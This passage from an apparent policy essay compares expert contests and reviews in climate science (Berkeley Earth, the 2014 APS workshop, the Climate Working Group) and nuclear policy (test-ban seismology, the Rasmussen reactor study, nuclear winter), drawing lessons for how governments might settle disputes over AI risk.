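| Red team, proposed in 2017 | Government officials would have chosen them | Nothing final | Nobody, because it never happened |
| Climate Working Group, 2025 | The US energy secretary | No rules shared with its critics | Apparently nobody |

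#### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, suspected that the standard records exaggerated global warming. He was influenced in part by Anthony Watts, a blogger and former television weatherman, who argued that too many thermometers were in cities, where buildings and roads hold heat. Climate scientists answered that they had already allowed for this. Muller founded the Berkeley Earth project with his daughter and reanalysed the land records. A quarter of the money, $150,000, came from the Koch brothers, whom Skepticblog's *Global Warming Skeptic Changes His Tune* (2011) calls the country's largest supporters of climate denial research.

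In March 2011 Watts wrote that he would accept whatever the project found, even if it proved him wrong. That October, Muller's team reported that the land had warmed about as much as earlier studies had found, and that cities made little difference to the global trend. Watts rejected the result. He complained, correctly, that the team had publicised its papers before peer review. He also objected to the span of years it had used, which his promise hadn't specified.

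Muller (2012), in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, went further and wrote that humans were "almost entirely the cause" of the warming, which was harder to establish from a temperature record. He relied largely on how closely the temperature curve followed the rise in carbon dioxide, while the IPCC used several other kinds of evidence. The National Association of Scholars' *After Climate Research, Physicist Richard Muller Says "Call Me a Converted Skeptic"* reports that Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked with the project, replied that the real question was whether human activity or natural variability dominated. Muller was right about the cause, but the project was more persuasive on the question it had been designed to answer, whether the thermometer readings were reliable.

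Most climate scientists learned little from the study, because it confirmed what they already believed. It was mainly valuable to people who distrusted those scientists, because a critic with money from the Koch brothers had checked the record and found it sound. Scientific American reported that prominent sceptics, including some Muller had once called collaborators, nevertheless rejected his work.

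#### The physicists' workshop

The American Physical Society reviews its public statements every five years. Its 2007 statement called the evidence for global warming "incontrovertible", and the Nobel laureate Ivar Giaever resigned in 2011 over that word. Steven Koonin, a physicist who had worked for BP and the US Energy Department, led the next review and held a workshop with six climate experts in January 2014. E&E News' *Semantic battle among physicists forces a restatement of their stance* describes three as well respected by most scientists, and the other three, Judith Curry, John Christy and Richard Lindzen, as well respected by sceptics. One of the mainstream scientists was Benjamin Santer, whose chapter had caused the row over the IPCC's 1995 report.

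Koonin's committee spent the day questioning the six about the IPCC's findings. The American Physical Society put the experts' biographies, their slides and a full transcript online. This was probably the closest any of the four came to Kantrowitz's court, because scientists from a neighbouring field questioned both sides on the record. But it didn't produce a joint list of agreed and disputed facts, the part Mazur had found most useful.

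Curry (2014) called the process remarkable and said she felt privileged to take part, but she wrote this in February, before it had produced a result. In September, Koonin published an essay in the Wall Street Journal headlined "Climate science is not settled". He later wrote in his book *Unsettled* (2021) that the workshop had shaken his belief that the science was mature. He had left the review by then. A news story attributed his departure to a "coup d'état", but the American Physical Society (2015) denied this, saying he had resigned to express more detailed views than a short statement allows.

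The society's new statement, adopted in November 2015, dropped "incontrovertible" but said that human influence had increasingly dominated warming since the mid-twentieth century. The sceptics may have affected the tone, but they didn't change the main conclusion.

#### The red team that never met

In April 2017 Koonin proposed a larger contest, modelled on military exercises in which a "red team" looks for weaknesses in a plan and a "blue team" defends it. The red team would write a critique of a major climate assessment, the blue team would reply, and the exchange would continue in public until the differences were clear.

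Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took up the idea and suggested televising it. A spokesman for the Heartland Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, said the government had asked the institute to help find scientists for the red team. Many climate scientists objected that the assessments had already been through several rounds of review, and that two equal teams would misrepresent the evidence. The White House stopped the plan that December.

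Koonin's proposed written exchanges had some merit, because each side would have had to answer the other's actual arguments. But Pruitt was a poor choice to organise them, because he was already trying to repeal climate rules and even an inconclusive contest would have helped him.

#### The Climate Working Group

Eight years later the Energy Department in effect convened a red team with no blue team to oppose it. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, chose five researchers who question mainstream climate science or policy: Koonin, Curry and Christy, who had all been at the 2014 workshop, plus Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. He chose them shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists from work on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

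In July 2025 the group reported that warming from carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive policies against it could do more harm than good. On the same day, the EPA proposed to withdraw its endangerment finding, the legal basis for its climate rules. More than 85 scientists and other experts replied with a 459-page critique that called the report biased and full of errors. The National Academies then published their own review, which concluded that the evidence that greenhouse gases harm people is beyond scientific dispute.

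Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over how Wright had formed the group. They sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which also makes the National Academies name their proposed committee members. S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) explains that the act requires government committees to have balanced viewpoints and meet in public. The department argued that the five had only exchanged facts with an official, and that the case no longer mattered because it had disbanded the group. Records showed that the five had met in secret at least 18 times.

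Judge William Young ruled in January 2026 that the Energy Department had broken the law, but he did not decide who was right about the climate. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he found that the government had repaired the harm by releasing its records, and he dismissed the EPA from the case. The report remains public, yet a department spokesman said the campaign groups had "sought to silence scientists" (Volcovici, *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law*).

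### Do contests give doubters too much credit?

A contest with equal teams can create false balance. Half the experts at the 2014 workshop were sceptics, which wrongly implied that climate scientists were evenly divided. American newspapers had long given a similar impression. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in *Balance as Bias* (2004) that 53% of the articles they sampled from four leading papers between 1988 and 2002 gave roughly equal attention to human and natural explanations of warming.

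Some industries have deliberately encouraged such doubt. American tobacco companies set up a committee in 1954 to fund research on smoking and health, and publicly questioned the link with cancer for decades. A 1969 memo at one of them, Brown & Williamson, contained the line "doubt is our product". Frederick Seitz, who accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review in 1996, had earlier overseen medical research grants for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In 1995, scientific advisers to the Global Climate Coalition, the industry group that lobbied at the IPCC's Madrid meeting, wrote in a draft that the contrarian theories offered no convincing argument against the standard account of greenhouse warming. The coalition kept questioning that account in public.

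A company that profits from delay gains as long as the argument continues, whether or not it wins a contest. This is a weakness in Mazur's version of the science court. If the court usually finds that nobody has the data to settle the remaining claims, opponents of regulation can quote that finding as a reason to wait. Publishing the agreed facts alongside the disputed ones makes this harder, but headline writers may mention only the dispute.

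The climate cases suggest that giving each side equal seats does most harm when the public mistakes equal representation for a judgment on the evidence. At the physicists' workshop, the six experts gave evidence but didn't write the society's statement, so the three sceptics could argue their case without controlling half of the conclusion. A televised contest between red and blue teams would have had no such safeguard. Berkeley Earth also shows that money from a donor with a stake in the result needn't determine it, at least when the scientists control what they publish.

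Excluding dissenters can also do harm. Phil Jones's email about keeping two papers out of an IPCC report helped the sceptics' cause more than the papers did, and a Nobel laureate resigned from the American Physical Society because it had called the evidence for global warming "incontrovertible". But including sceptics didn't reliably win their trust. Watts welcomed Berkeley Earth before it released its findings, then rejected them. Nobody measured how these contests affected public trust, so the claim that excluding dissenters destroys it is plausible but unproven.

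A balanced panel is harder even to define for AI, because expert opinion depends so much on the question. In Field's survey, nearly half the experts thought people overstate catastrophic risks, but a large majority thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. A panel with equal numbers on each side would roughly match opinion on the first question but not on the second. A list of precise claims avoids some of this difficulty, because readers can judge each claim without counting its supporters.

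### What the useful contests had in common

Berkeley Earth, the physicists' workshop and Mazur's small trials were the most useful of these efforts, although none ended a public dispute. Neutral organisers don't explain why they were more useful, since Muller began as a critic of the temperature records and Koonin chose all six of his experts. But neither could dictate the outcome. Muller's team published its data and methods for others to check, and the society's council had the final say on its statement. Wright, by contrast, chose only people who shared his doubts, and his department released their report on the day the EPA needed it.

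In the useful contests, the available evidence could also answer the question. Thermometers could show whether the land had warmed, and Becker and Marino could rewrite a vague claim as a testable one. A contest about AI would therefore work better if it addressed whether good security can contain AI agents rather than whether AI will cause extinction. Both sides would have to agree on the test and on what each result would mean. Watts's broken promise is a reason to write down the details, including which data count and who may declare the test invalid.

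Both sides also had to answer each other. Mazur made Becker and Marino respond to criticism before he accepted their list, and the physicists could question a sceptic and a mainstream scientist about the same finding. The Climate Working Group and its critics wrote hundreds of pages, but no referee made either side say which of the other's points it accepted.

Finally, the answer has to come in time to affect the decision. The Minnesota farmers wanted construction to stop while the court sat, and a contest over a new AI model would raise the same problem if the company kept using the model in the meantime. Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would leave some time for a narrow contest, but in Minnesota two months of negotiation weren't enough to choose who would run the court.

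## When did expert reviews change nuclear policy?

Since the 1950s governments have repeatedly asked experts to judge nuclear dangers that nobody could safely test. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War helped start negotiations to ban weapons tests, but their later disagreements helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty's ban. A study of reactor accidents lost its credibility as a forecast but changed how regulators work. Research on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, became famous without clearly changing any country's strategy.

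### Fallout and the UN radiation committee

In 1954 a 15-megaton American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. One man died and several others fell seriously ill. Later that year debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, describes the argument that followed. Linus Pauling, who won the 1954 Nobel Prize in chemistry, predicted that more people would die of cancer if atmospheric tests continued. Edward Teller, a leading promoter of nuclear weapons, answered that smoking would shorten lives far more than fallout would.

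Pauling and Teller could both have been right. Suppose fallout gave each person a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. A smoker could reasonably ignore that risk, but among the 3 billion people then alive it would cause 30,000 deaths. They also disagreed about the size of the risk and the value of testing, which measuring radioactivity could not settle.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both ran the American nuclear tests and assessed their fallout. Critics widely dismissed its February 1955 report as a biased defence of testing. That December the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, with both superpowers among its members. The committee first met in March 1956. According to the UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006), the committee's 1958 and 1962 reports summed up what scientists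 knew about human exposure to radiation.

The committee has since claimed that these reports laid the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty. This is plausible but hard to prove, because other developments also made a treaty more likely. By the spring of 1962 fallout had risen significantly worldwide, and several scientists warned that radioactive iodine might make milk unsafe. The United States was also shifting its strategy towards attacks on Soviet weapons, so it needed fewer very large warheads and therefore fewer atmospheric tests. Any country could check the committee's figures by measuring the radioactivity in its own milk, an advantage that an AI panel lacks.

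### How the Geneva experts agreed on a network

The American government wanted scientists to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests before diplomats discussed a treaty, because a test ban would be worth little if one side could cheat. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused because he considered a ban a political matter. President Eisenhower replied that such studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, but the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

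The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account declassified by the CIA, describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West, although eight countries took part. The three American delegates were an opponent of a ban, a moderate supporter and a chairman whom Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* calls "neutral". The American secretary of state said they would need no political guidance, but the Soviet Union sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists.

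The experts soon agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal tests in the air, and that sound waves would reveal tests in the sea. An underground test might produce only seismic waves, which earthquakes produce too. The experts accepted only one method for telling them apart, which was to check the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every distant station should first record an upward movement. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should first record a downward movement. Background noise can easily hide this first movement, so the method needs many stations.

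The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a test in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, about a ninth of the Hiroshima bomb's. They had to work out from this one test how large a network the world would need.

| Proposal | Network | What it was meant to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 posts, with existing earthquake stations for underground tests | No stated minimum size |
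| American | About 650 stations | 90% of events equal to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160–170 posts on land and 10 ships | 90% of events equal to 5 kilotons or more |

Both superpowers accepted the British compromise. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes on land each year would look like underground explosions of about five kilotons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, one side might have to suspect the other of cheating two to eight times a month. Inspectors would then have to search 40 to 80 square miles. The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. Western governments wanted every suspicious event to lead to one, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

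Few expert reports have changed policy as quickly as this one. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed treaty negotiations and offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of the talks. The three nuclear powers hurried through more tests that autumn and then paused testing until September 1961. However, Eisenhower already wanted a ban and mostly needed grounds for pursuing one.

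### New data and the "big hole"

The American tests of October 1958 included several underground explosions. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviet side that, according to the new data, the smallest explosion the network would reliably identify was about 20 kilotons instead of five. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year might look like five-kiloton tests.

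A new theory made detection look harder still. At Teller's suggestion, scientists at RAND calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This might shrink the seismic signal by a factor of 300, making a 300-kiloton bomb look like a one-kiloton bomb. Albert Latter of RAND, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, one of the ban's best-known supporters, presented the theory together to Soviet scientists. The theory damaged Bethe's own cause, so his part in presenting it is good evidence that it was more than a political manoeuvre. Bethe later said the Russians seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

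Richards and Zavales report that the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could put it into practice, while Barth writes that they rejected it as speculation. Small chemical explosions in 1960 confirmed that cavities muffle a blast, though by a factor of less than 300. Digging the cavity was harder. By 1965 an American project had spent more than $3.2 million preparing a muffled test of only 100 tons and had not started digging.

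The two sides' scientists met again in Geneva in November and December 1959. They had the same measurements but drew different lines through them to relate an explosion's seismic magnitude, M, to its yield in kilotons, Y:

American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, the Americans concluded that inspectors would have to pick out a one-kiloton test from about 25,000 earthquakes a year, while the Soviet scientists put the number at about 3,000. At 20 kilotons the formulas nearly agree, giving 4.95 and 5.07, so the dispute was mainly about small explosions, on which there was the least data.

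Each side had technical reasons for its choice. The Soviet scientists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans used every reading and accused the Soviet scientists of bad statistics. Barth read the transcripts and found no sign that either government had told its scientists to distort the data, or that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. Yet the scientists split entirely by nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban.

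Later research supported neither formula exactly. By 1981 seismologists were using a formula for the Nevada site that gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton test, almost exactly halfway between the earlier two results. But the Soviet scientists were closer to the truth about whether a network could police a ban. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero.

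Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists, treated the 1958 report as binding, while the Americans thought new data could overturn it. The experts had not agreed on how to revise their findings. In 1959 the delegations couldn't write a joint conclusion, so they issued a list of agreed improvements and three separate national statements. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone avoided the problem of how to revise findings by scheduling reviews in advance.

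### Why the 1963 treaty left underground tests out

After that the diplomats mostly argued over inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the United States wanted eight to ten and the Soviet Union offered two to three. Seismologists could estimate how many events a network would fail to identify, but they couldn't say how many of these a government should tolerate. Richards and Zavales argue that officials kept asking technical experts to answer this political question, and that this still happens in debates about test bans.

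The Pugwash Conferences, an informal forum, produced one of the more promising ideas. They began in 1957 in Pugwash, Canada, and brought together scientists from both blocs as private individuals. Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend, so they were not fully independent, but they could discuss a proposal without committing Moscow to it. At the 1962 conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that no host country could secretly alter.

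The Soviet government took up the idea within weeks, hoping that the boxes would replace inspections. The Americans would not give up inspections but agreed to discuss the boxes. They thought seven boxes on Soviet territory might be enough, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. The talks ended in January 1963 without a deal. The scientists had found an option that both governments took seriously, but the governments still had to agree on the numbers.

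By then, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both governments more eager to reach an agreement. In July 1963 their negotiators took only ten days to agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests with its own equipment, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It would still reduce fallout, which had first turned the public against testing.

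Doubts about seismology were only part of the reason the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. President Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate and wanted a larger majority, but a complete ban had too little support there. The American military also made continued underground testing a condition of its support for the treaty. Better science might not have been enough to secure a complete ban, though it would have deprived opponents of one of their best arguments.

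Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor such tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. They estimate that the network proposed in 1958, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better. Monitoring improved partly because the dispute led the US Defense Department to raise government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold. Some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations, whose records also helped scientists understand how the continents move. Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive test ban until 1996.

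### How the Rasmussen study calculated the risk of a reactor accident

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely a serious accident was at an American nuclear power plant. Congress wanted advice on a law that limits the industry's liability for such accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the three-year, $3 million study with Saul Levine, a member of the commission's staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975, acknowledges in a history that some officials hoped to prove reactors safe. Others were nervous. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" asked Stephen Hanauer, one of the Atomic Energy Commission's safety experts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

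No American power plant had suffered a meltdown that released large amounts of radiation, so Rasmussen's team couldn't estimate the risk by counting past disasters. It divided an accident into smaller failures, for which there were some records. An event tree starts with a problem such as a broken pipe and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and traces the faults that could have caused it. If two parts must both fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure. If either failure would be enough, the analyst adds them, which is accurate enough when both are small.

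The team used this method to estimate the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It expected most meltdowns to kill few people, because the worst consequences also required bad luck, such as wind blowing towards a city. The October 1975 press release stated the risks with much more confidence than the calculations justified. It put the chance of someone living near a plant dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, and stated that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

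### Why shared causes break the calculation

Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can keep it cool. Each fails once in every 1,000 times that operators need it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from something that would stop both pumps, such as a fire in their shared cables. The chance of a shared failure is then 1 in 10,000. This alone makes a double failure 100 times as likely as in the first calculation.

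In general, let *p* be the chance that one pump fails and *β* the share of failures that would affect every pump. For *n* pumps, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

| Pumps | No shared causes | One failure in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

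A third pump hardly helps, because the fire stops all three, though it would make the system 1,000 times safer if the pumps failed independently. The result also depends heavily on *β*, which engineers may not know. If *β* could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, the chance of losing two pumps could range from 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 5,000.

In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems at once. Operators improvised another way to keep the core cool, and nobody was seriously hurt. The accident suggested that engineers using the report's method could underestimate failures with a shared cause, and that the method had no good way to account for people's ability to adapt.

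The same problem affects forecasts about AI. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration got their low estimates by multiplying the probabilities of many events. If one cause, such as an AI system far more capable than anyone expected, made several of those events likely at once, the true probability would be higher. Concerned participants reasoned the same way about survival and could make the opposite mistake, because one success, such as a reliable way to give AI the right goals, might remove several dangers at once.

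### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked the Rasmussen study so strongly that Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear power, complained to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In July 1977 the commission appointed seven people to review the study under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. It wanted a wide range of opinion on nuclear safety, and the panel included both Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and critic of nuclear policy, and Walter Loewenstein of the electricity industry's research institute.

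After a year of review and testimony, the group published *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The group judged the method sound but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the margins of error were "greatly understated". The study's team had too little data, had used some wrong statistical methods and could not properly count failures with shared causes. But it had also often assumed the worst where it was unsure, and had given operators no credit for adapting.

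Lewis and colleagues also found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could not review it properly. Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms of the draft. The summary, which most politicians and members of the public read instead of the full report, did not adequately cover uncertainty or the full consequences of an accident. Lewis told the commission that it was really a public statement that reactors were safe, rather than a summary of the report.

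All seven members signed the review, probably because the commission had asked them what the study had achieved and where it fell short, not whether the country should build more reactors. Von Hippel added a footnote doubting that the method could ever give much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience alone could show. Readers could therefore see exactly where he disagreed, whereas the UN panel's report on AI doesn't show exactly where its members disagree.

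In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the Lewis review's findings. It withdrew any past endorsement of the study's summary and no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of accident risk as reliable. It told staff to send the review with every copy of the study. But it also supported wider use of the study's method where there was enough data.

The industry's research institute disagreed about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study had probably overstated the risk and that, if it had understated it, the error was a factor of less than four. Lewis agreed on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right, though nobody could tell.

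Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misunderstood their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of one reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped. The accident followed almost exactly the pattern of small leaks and human error that Rasmussen's team had identified as important dangers. Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators paid this finding too little attention.

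The accident did not show that the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was wrong. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of at least one meltdown. The accident was therefore surprising, but one event isn't enough to tell whether the true figure was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000.

The accident did revive the study's method. Official investigators recommended wider use of it, and in 1988 the commission asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using such analysis in all regulation where the data allowed. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the commission, credits Rasmussen's work with introducing risk assessment to reactor regulation. The study turned out to be most useful for comparing dangers within a plant, which depends much less on the overall probability.

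### Nuclear winter and the milder estimates of 1986

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist in Los Angeles, realised that the smoke could also make temperatures drop severely. He worked out the effect with three NASA scientists and the astronomer Carl Sagan, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). Their paper of December 1983 predicted temperatures of about −25°C in the middle of continents after many kinds of nuclear war. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the warmth of the oceans.

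Sagan (1983) began an article in Foreign Affairs by saying that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence. He then argued for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 warheads and raised the possibility of human extinction. He argued for the policy openly, so this was not what Roger Pielke calls stealth advocacy. But because the policy came so soon after the finding, opponents could easily treat the two as one. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" and argued that nobody knew enough to say how much a nuclear war would cool the planet, though he did not deny that it could.

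Several reviews soon followed. In the United States, the National Research Council published *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), and Canada's Royal Society and an international committee of scientists published their own reviews. Each concluded that nuclear winter was a clear possibility, despite large uncertainties. The reviews gave the idea much more authority than one paper by a famous astronomer could.

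A year later, in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) described results from a better model that included winds and the heat stored in oceans. They found less cooling, closer to autumn than winter, and considered extinction very unlikely. They still thought disruption to farming could kill many people far from the fighting. Other researchers also found less cooling for a given amount of soot, but became more certain that survivors over wide areas would suffer.

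The milder results hurt the scientists' reputation, partly because the first predictions had received so much publicity. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a critical article, quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Rathjens himself had long supported arms control and later ran the Pugwash Conferences.

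### Did nuclear winter influence Reagan and Gorbachev?

President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both mentioned nuclear winter. In a 1985 interview, Reagan said that many respected scientists expected a nuclear war to have no winner, and he compared its effects to volcanic eruptions that had once brought snow in July. Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. These remarks show that both leaders knew of the research, but not that it changed what they did. Gorbachev was speaking long after the event, and he had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including the Soviet Union's weak economy.

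The American government's response suggests that the nuclear winter finding had little effect on policy. In 1985 the Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter was possible, and argued that this made its existing plans, including a missile shield, more important. Sagan had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from the same science. Supporters of disarmament and supporters of deterrence could both say that nuclear winter had proved them right.

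Public interest faded when the Cold War ended. From 2007, new studies considered smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. But Johns Hopkins APL (2024) found that, judging by public information, government interest had stayed low.

### Two new reviews

In 2021 Congress asked for another assessment. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews existing research but does no new modelling and does not estimate how a particular war would affect the climate. Congress excluded radioactive fallout from the study. The committee described four scenarios for future researchers to model, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It noted that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have.

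To predict the effect on people, researchers have to know which targets a country would hit, what would burn, how high the smoke would rise, how the climate would respond, and what would happen to crops and trade. The committee explained that each step adds uncertainty. If a calculation multiplied six quantities, and each could be twice or half its best estimate, the result could be 64 times too high or too low.

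*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a division between scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories, who mostly do not. Ross sympathises with the first group and points out that the laboratories benefit from spending on weapons. Rathjens, Thompson and Schneider are exceptions to this division, since they all worked outside those laboratories. Ross also reports wide agreement that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling. The two groups differ over how much soot would get there, so answering that question could help settle their disagreement.

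The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for the Academies' study. The committee largely avoided saying which group's research was more credible. This spared it an accusation of bias, but officials learned more about what scientists don't know than about which estimate to use. The committee recommended that agencies support projects in which different groups run their models on the same cases to find out why their results differ. Brian Toon, one of the scientists behind the 1983 paper, has complained that no federal agency has set up a research programme, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a notice for a Stanford lecture. Nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, though doing so would help to answer the question about soot.

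The UN General Assembly created a separate panel in December 2024 to study the effects of nuclear war, including fallout, and its report is due in 2027. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* describes 21 experts who serve in a personal capacity, as the members of the UN's AI panel do. UNA-UK reports that 144 countries supported the resolution. France, Russia and Britain voted against it, the United States abstained and China voted in favour, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. Britain had welcomed the AI panel, so a government's attitude to scientific panels seems to depend on what it expects them to find.

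The panel's deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, has already given opponents a reason to doubt its neutrality. He is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, and he may know more about the effects of a nuclear weapon than almost any other scientist alive. But Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* quotes him as hoping to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". He announced this conclusion before the panel had done its work, and Thompson and Schneider thought it very unlikely in 1986.

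Pugwash still works alongside official bodies. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers from a workshop the group helped organise in Stockholm in June, and presents them as a way to connect the UN panel's science with policy.

### Which dispute is closest to the one over AI?

The dispute over nuclear winter is the closest match to the one over AI risk. Both involve estimating a disaster that has never happened and that nobody could deliberately test. Toon says estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth, and predictions about AI cover a similar range. Some of the best-known scientists to warn of the danger also campaigned for a particular policy. Critics in both disputes emphasise uncertainty and long chains of assumptions, and some work for institutions that would lose money or influence if governments acted on the warning.

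The most important difference is that a nuclear winter would follow a nuclear war, which almost everyone already wants to avoid, including people who doubt the climate models. Governments could therefore leave the question about soot unanswered for 40 years and still have their main reason for avoiding nuclear war. But many people want the AI development that might cause a disaster, because they expect it to cure diseases and make them richer. Governments can't postpone the question about AI in the same way, because companies keep building more capable systems while the experts argue.

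The physics of nuclear winter is also better understood than AI risk. Scientists on both sides of the dispute can name the steps from a burning city to a failed harvest, and could measure several of them. AI experts disagree about what steps would lead to a catastrophe. Some expect a system to pursue goals of its own, others expect people to misuse it, and Emily Bender would object to listing such steps at all.

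The test ban is a better guide than nuclear winter for governments trying to agree on limits for AI, because they too would need to know whether a rival was cheating and decide how much undetected cheating they could accept. But a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and nobody has shown that training a dangerous AI system would produce a signal that outsiders could detect so easily.
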